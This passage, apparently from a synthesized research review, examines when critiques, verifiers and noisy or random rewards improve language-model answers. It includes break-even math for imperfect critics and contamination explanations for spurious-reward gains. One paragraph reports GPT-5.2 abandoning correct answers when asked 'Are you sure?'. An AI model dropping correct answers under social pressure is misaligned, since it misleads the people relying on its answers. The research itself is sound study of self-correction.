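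These results make it harder to compare feedback with its placebo. A real critique often quotes the faulty line, and a stripped one usually leaves it out. A small model could do better with the stripped version because it has less faulty text to copy, even if the critique is accurate and the model can partly use it. İşcan suggests something similar for his own results, that describing a failure makes a model more likely to repeat it, but his experiment could not test this directly. An experiment could test it by quoting the same failed line in both versions and changing only the comments about it.

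### Why a placebo helps in one task and hurts in another

The lie-detection loop had no checker and GPT-4's revised list was final, so every bad suggestion it accepted could lower the score. In iFlip and in İşcan's experiments, a checker tested each attempt and one success was enough. Bad advice then does little harm and variety helps a lot, so irrelevant feedback can outperform good feedback even when each attempt it produces is less likely to succeed. If good feedback leads a model to the same program four times, and that program has a 20% chance of passing, the overall chance of success is still 20%. If irrelevant feedback leads to four different programs, each with an independent 15% chance, at least one passes 48% of the time.

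This could explain why random words did well in iFlip and shuffled critiques did badly in Diplomacy. A direct test would use the same task with and without the checker. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence by letting the loop continue after the label had changed. With confidence feedback on SNLI premises, the share of changed labels then fell from 66.0% to 34.0% because later revisions undid earlier successes. They did not report results for random words under this condition.

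The tasks also differ in how much the feedback's content could help. GPT-4's feedback on Diplomacy named particular messages and compared them with the players' orders, so a model could use a correct point directly to improve its list. But a list of influential words shows only which words affect a classifier's output, not what to write instead, and naming an error in a program may not help a small model fix it.

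Model size probably also matters. GPT-4 showed the clearest benefit from content, and models with at most 7 billion parameters showed the clearest failures. A larger model may be better at turning a correct diagnosis into a repair and less likely to copy. Gumaan reports that the copying effect weakened as models grew, although it remained the larger of the two at every size he tested. But the studies of small and large models also used different tasks, feedback and stop rules, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

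The iFlip results don't show whether larger models gain more from accurate feedback than from random words, because Wang and colleagues ran the random-word placebo only on the smallest of the three models, which has 7 billion parameters. On SNLI premises, written critiques beat SHAP's word lists by 5.1 points with that model, 14.4 points with Qwen3-32B and 4.4 points with Llama-3.3-70B, so the advantage did not grow steadily with size.

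## Feedback that is right only part of the time

Shuffling critiques, as in the Diplomacy study, corrupts nearly all of them at once. Real critics are right some of the time, and an experimenter can imitate them by corrupting a known share of the feedback, such as 0%, 20% and 40%, and plotting the score against that share. If the score falls as the share rises, the model is using the content. If the score stays flat, the gain may come from something the corruption left alone, such as the extra attempt, or the model may recognise bad feedback and ignore it. Counting how often the model follows correct and corrupted feedback helps to separate these explanations, because a model that filters its feedback will follow correct feedback more often.

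The range of error rates tested also matters. Flipping half of a critic's right-or-wrong verdicts at random removes all their information, and flipping more than half makes them misleading. An experiment that flips at most 30% never tests useless feedback, so performance that stays flat over that range may only mean that a weak signal was enough.

The experimenter also has to choose which errors to add. A critic can flag a right answer as wrong or miss a wrong one, and these mistakes do different kinds of harm.

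### The break-even point for an imperfect critic

Suppose a model answers a share p of its questions correctly. A critic flags wrong answers at rate s and right answers at rate a, and the model revises only flagged answers. Revision repairs a flagged wrong answer with probability r and damages a flagged right one with probability d. Of all the answers, (1 − p)s are wrong and flagged, and pa are right and flagged, so

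gain = (1 − p)sr − pad.

This is the earlier identity for one round, with the repair rate f split into sr and the damage rate b split into ad. The gain is zero when p = sr/(sr + ad), and the critic helps only models that start below that accuracy. With s = 0.6, a = 0.1, r = 0.4 and d = 0.6:

| Initial accuracy | Added by repairs | Lost to damage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 points | 3.0 points | +9.0 |
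| 80% | 4.8 points | 4.8 points | 0 |
| 90% | 2.4 points | 5.4 points | −3.0 |

The same critic helps a weak model and harms a strong one, although it is six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so 60% of the critic's flags are false alarms and only 40% of the flagged answers are wrong. With these values of r and d, at least d/(r + d), or 60%, of the flagged answers must be wrong for the feedback to break even.

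Missed errors by themselves leave the score where it was, but false alarms can push it far below the starting point. If the critic above misses a fifth of the errors it used to flag, s falls to 0.48, and the gain for the 50% model drops from 9.0 points to 6.6. If it instead flags a fifth of the right answers it used to accept, a rises to 0.28 and the gain drops to 3.6. For the 90% model, the missed errors lower the score by only half a point, and the false alarms lower it by almost ten.

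Flipping verdicts at random adds both kinds of mistake. If a share q of the verdicts is flipped, s becomes s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q, and a changes in the same way. For the 50% model, the gain falls linearly from 9.0 points with no flips to 3.4 with 20% flipped and −2.2 with 40%. At 40%, the critic still flags wrong answers more often than right ones (52% against 42%), so its verdicts carry some information, but following them lowers the score.

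### Critics in practice

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same identity and checks it on claims about molecular formulas. At first, 22% of the claims were wrong. The verifier flagged 82% of these, and regeneration corrected 97% of the flagged ones, with negligible damage. The identity predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%. Repair was so reliable because the procedure gave the model the reference value for each flagged claim, which left it little to work out. For formation energy, only 28% of the claims the verifier flagged were wrong. Even with 97% repair, such a verifier would reduce errors only if revision damaged fewer than about 38% of the right claims it flagged.

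A critic that finds more errors is not necessarily more useful. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares self-review with review by a model from another family. Self-review detected errors at the highest rate of any condition but produced no significant gain, because it also rejected 35% of the right answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while the reviewer from another family made 2.3 and produced the only significant gain.

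Self-review did little damage only because the model mostly ignored it. Of the 18 right answers that self-review rejected, the model returned 15 unchanged and made the other three wrong. So a was 35%, d about 17%, and the damage rate b about 6%. If the model had changed every rejected answer, its accuracy would have fallen below its score without review. An experimenter who looked only at b might credit the low damage to accurate reviews rather than to how rarely the model acted on them. A model that acted on the same reviews more often could do much worse.

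The wording of the feedback can also change d. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of 20 right answers, while models that the paper classes as compliant abandoned none. In a further test, such changes depended on a phrase stating that the model had previously evaluated the problem incorrectly. Without that phrase, the critique caused no changes from right to wrong in GPT-5.2 or GPT-4 Turbo. The samples are tiny, so even zero changes in 20 answers is compatible with a true rate of around 15%.

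Reitich found that swapping the answering and re-solving models changes both the repair rate and the damage rate, so values of s, a, r and d measured on one pair of models may not apply to another.

### Telling a model where it went wrong

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, on five kinds of task. Human annotators marked the first logical error, if any, in each solution for four of the tasks, and a program did so for the fifth. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested as critics, identified the error's exact location, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 52.9% of the time.

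They then gave PaLM 2 the true locations. The procedure deleted the faulty step and everything after it, sampled up to eight replacements until one differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. The model read no critique, so wording could not influence the result. As a control, they ran the same procedure from randomly chosen locations. The break-even accuracies below are f/(f + b), calculated from their repair and damage rates:

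| Task (average steps) | True location: repaired, damaged | Break-even | Random location: repaired, damaged | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting (11.7) | 23.5%, 11.1% | 68% | 11.8%, 15.6% | 43% |
| Tracking shuffled objects (5.4) | 43.9%, 6.7% | 87% | 20.4%, 6.7% | 75% |
| Logical deduction (8.3) | 36.9%, 11.4% | 76% | 21.6%, 13.3% | 62% |
| Multi-step arithmetic (5.0) | 18.0%, 0% | 100% | 10.6%, 8.9% | 54% |
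| Completing brackets (24.5) | 18.1%, 6.8% | 73% | 5.2%, 15.9% | 24% |

Random locations produced between 29% and 59% as many repairs as true ones. A researcher who compared only the answers before and after feedback would have credited all of those repairs to knowing the location. The additional repairs with true locations are good evidence that the content helped, since the repair rates come from at least 255 wrong answers per task. The damage rates are much less certain, because four of the tasks had only 45 right answers each, and on word sorting the two conditions differ by two answers.

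The random control does not completely isolate the effect of location. The true label also indicates which solutions have no mistake and should be left alone, while the random label may cause the procedure to revise a sound solution or skip a faulty one. A third condition, with a random location but only in solutions known to contain a mistake, would separate the effect of identifying which solutions to revise from the effect of locating the mistake.

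A solution with a faulty step can also reach the right answer. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 solutions contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 with right answers did. A perfect error-finder would flag most of the solutions with right answers, which helps explain why even feedback with the true location of the mistake made some right answers wrong.

Tyen and colleagues also ran one of the few graded-noise tests of correction at inference time. They simulated critics that gave the true error location a chosen share of the time and a wrong one otherwise, with the wrong locations drawn to match the distribution in the data. On most tasks, the repair rate exceeded the damage rate once the critic was about 60–70% accurate. This threshold is lower than it sounds, because a model that is usually right can still lose accuracy when f is greater than b.

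The same holds in their example with true locations. On shuffled objects, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would fall to 92.8%.

No critic tested reached 60% overall, although GPT-4 reached 90.7% on the shuffled objects task when it reasoned about each step. A small classifier, tested on each of five tasks after training on the other four, beat a larger prompted model on four of them but never exceeded 38%. Checking every step separately also made models more likely to find faults in sound solutions. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of raising at least one.

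### Flipping 20, 40 and 60 per cent of a signal

*Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) added graded noise to a procedure that revises a model's instructions instead of its answers. An assistant built on GPT-4o mini held simulated conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains. One model commented on each turn, predicting the user's mood and whether the conversation would succeed, and another rewrote the assistant's instructions based on those comments. The assistant succeeded in 42.0% of conversations at first and 61.9% with the full method, averaged over five models used for the comments and rewriting.

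The researchers then flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the external evaluation signal. With up to 40% flipped, performance stayed close to the result with no flips, but it declined at 60%. They note that flipping 60% reverses the signal on average, and they attribute the stability at lower levels to the turn-by-turn comments, which do not depend on the external signal.

If flipping half of a yes/no signal leaves it right as often as wrong, then flipping a fraction q leaves 1 − 2q of its original strength. At 40%, only a fifth of that strength is left, yet the method still worked about as well. This supports the explanation that much of the gain came from something other than the signal. But the decline at 60% suggests that the model was using the signal, because a signal it ignored could not have made its results worse. A condition with no external signal would help show how much the signal contributed.

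After each round of comments, the procedure tried two new sets of instructions and kept the one with the higher validation score. If the flips did not affect that score, this selection could also have discarded instructions based on bad feedback. The test was fairly small, with four training runs evaluated on 100 conversations each, so it could easily have missed a loss of about five points.

### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

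Random flips are a mild form of corruption because they tend to cancel out over repeated verdicts. If each verdict is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of 25 verdicts is right 85% of the time. Systematic errors recur instead, so a calculator check would pass Christina's $18 every time. In a correction loop, a checker that errs at random might accept a right answer the second time it appears, but a checker that is systematically wrong about that answer would keep rejecting it.

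Researchers who train models have argued about this difference. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that training still worked with up to 40% of the rewards randomly flipped, but objects that practical checkers usually follow fixed rules, so their mistakes are not random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flips unit test results in four patterns, from single outcomes to whole batches, but draws new flips each time a problem comes up. The paper acknowledges that these controlled tests do not model a checker's persistent blind spots.

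An experiment that varies the amount of noise in the feedback should include a condition with repeated errors. For example, the experimenter could corrupt 20% of the verdicts at random, then corrupt the same share by always misjudging one type of problem. If only the second condition hurts performance, the model or the training procedure was averaging out the random errors.

False alarms and missed errors also need separate settings in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) rewards 10% of wrong answers and withholds the reward from 20% of right ones. An experimenter who knows these rates can restore the correct averages by subtracting 0.1 from every reward and dividing by 1 − 0.1 − 0.2. A wrong answer's average then goes from 0.1 to 0, and a right answer's from 0.8 to 1. Training with the corrected rewards stayed close to training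 with clean ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes a similar correction and assumes that the two error rates add up to less than 1. For a critic, that means s > a. The critic in the worked example meets this condition even when it lowers a strong model's score. A model revising a single answer has to act on one verdict and can't average a weak signal over many answers, as training can.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

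The most surprising result with corrupted feedback also comes from training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward. These are its gains in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 AIME:

| What earned the reward | MATH-500 (49.4% before training) | AIME 2024 |
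|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| A chosen wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Chance, half of the time | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| An answer in the requested box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Random rewards gave a Qwen model almost three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 that correct rewards did. Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards nearly always failed to help models and sometimes made them worse. Two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained significantly only from rewards for correct answers. An experimenter who tested only the Qwen model, with a growing share of random rewards, might wrongly conclude that RLVR tolerates almost any amount of noise.

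The researchers chose the wrong answers by taking the model's most common answer to each training question and keeping the questions where it was wrong. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the truth, so training still rewarded mostly sound reasoning. If so, these wrong answers gave partly correct feedback.

Random rewards contain no such hint, and Shao and colleagues explain their effect by a limit in the training algorithm, GRPO. The limit keeps each update from changing a token's probability too much, for example by more than 20% of its old value. Above the upper limit, rewards stop raising the probability but penalties can still lower it. Below the lower limit, penalties stop lowering it but rewards can still raise it. A token at 50% can cross either limit, at 40% or 60%. A token at 85% can never reach its upper limit of 102%, so only the lower limit can affect it, and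 that limit favors increases. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65.0% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing Python to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

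The habit of writing code does not explain all of the gain. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 persisted, but the gains on harder benchmarks shrank.

### Memory, existing ability and weak baselines

The strongest reply is that the model had already seen the test problems, which is known as contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the full question. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out later, Qwen completed none and answered 2.0% correctly. These figures are hard to explain without memorisation.

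These experiments therefore need a control benchmark that the model cannot have seen. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding errors made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' own results are similar. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

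Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, produced the earlier gains. Their clean test doesn't quite establish that, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Long calculations with decimals may give the model fewer chances to use the strategies that random rewards strengthen. The correct reward also gave partial credit for answers that were close, while the MATH-500 rewards gave either full credit or none. New competition problems of the same type as those in MATH-500 would make a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorized answers alone cannot explain.

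Clean training questions are not enough for this control, because a model can still have memorised the test questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, which leaves this problem open. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the model layers that retrieve memorised answers. It treats questions as leaked if the model's answers change from wrong to right during training, so it assumes part of what a contamination test should establish.

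Another reply is that spurious training brings out an ability the model already has. The effect is not unique to Qwen, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two types of task. Experiments therefore need to cover several model families and tasks, and to measure what each model could do before training. One such measure is pass@k, because a model that could already find the answer in one of 16 attempts may have learned only to give it first. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on the new arithmetic problems, Qwen trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.

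The last reply is that the untrained models' starting scores may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases the trained model scored below a correctly tested untrained one. Experiments can control for this by testing the untrained model with a suitable prompt, recommended sampling settings, enough tokens and a scoring program that can read its answers. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply lowered Qwen's score before training, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to the level it reached without that format.

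Shao and colleagues later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, apparently in percentage points, compared with the default prompt. That is nearly as large as the gain from training with random rewards. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, they write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models can arise without "genuine capability improvements".
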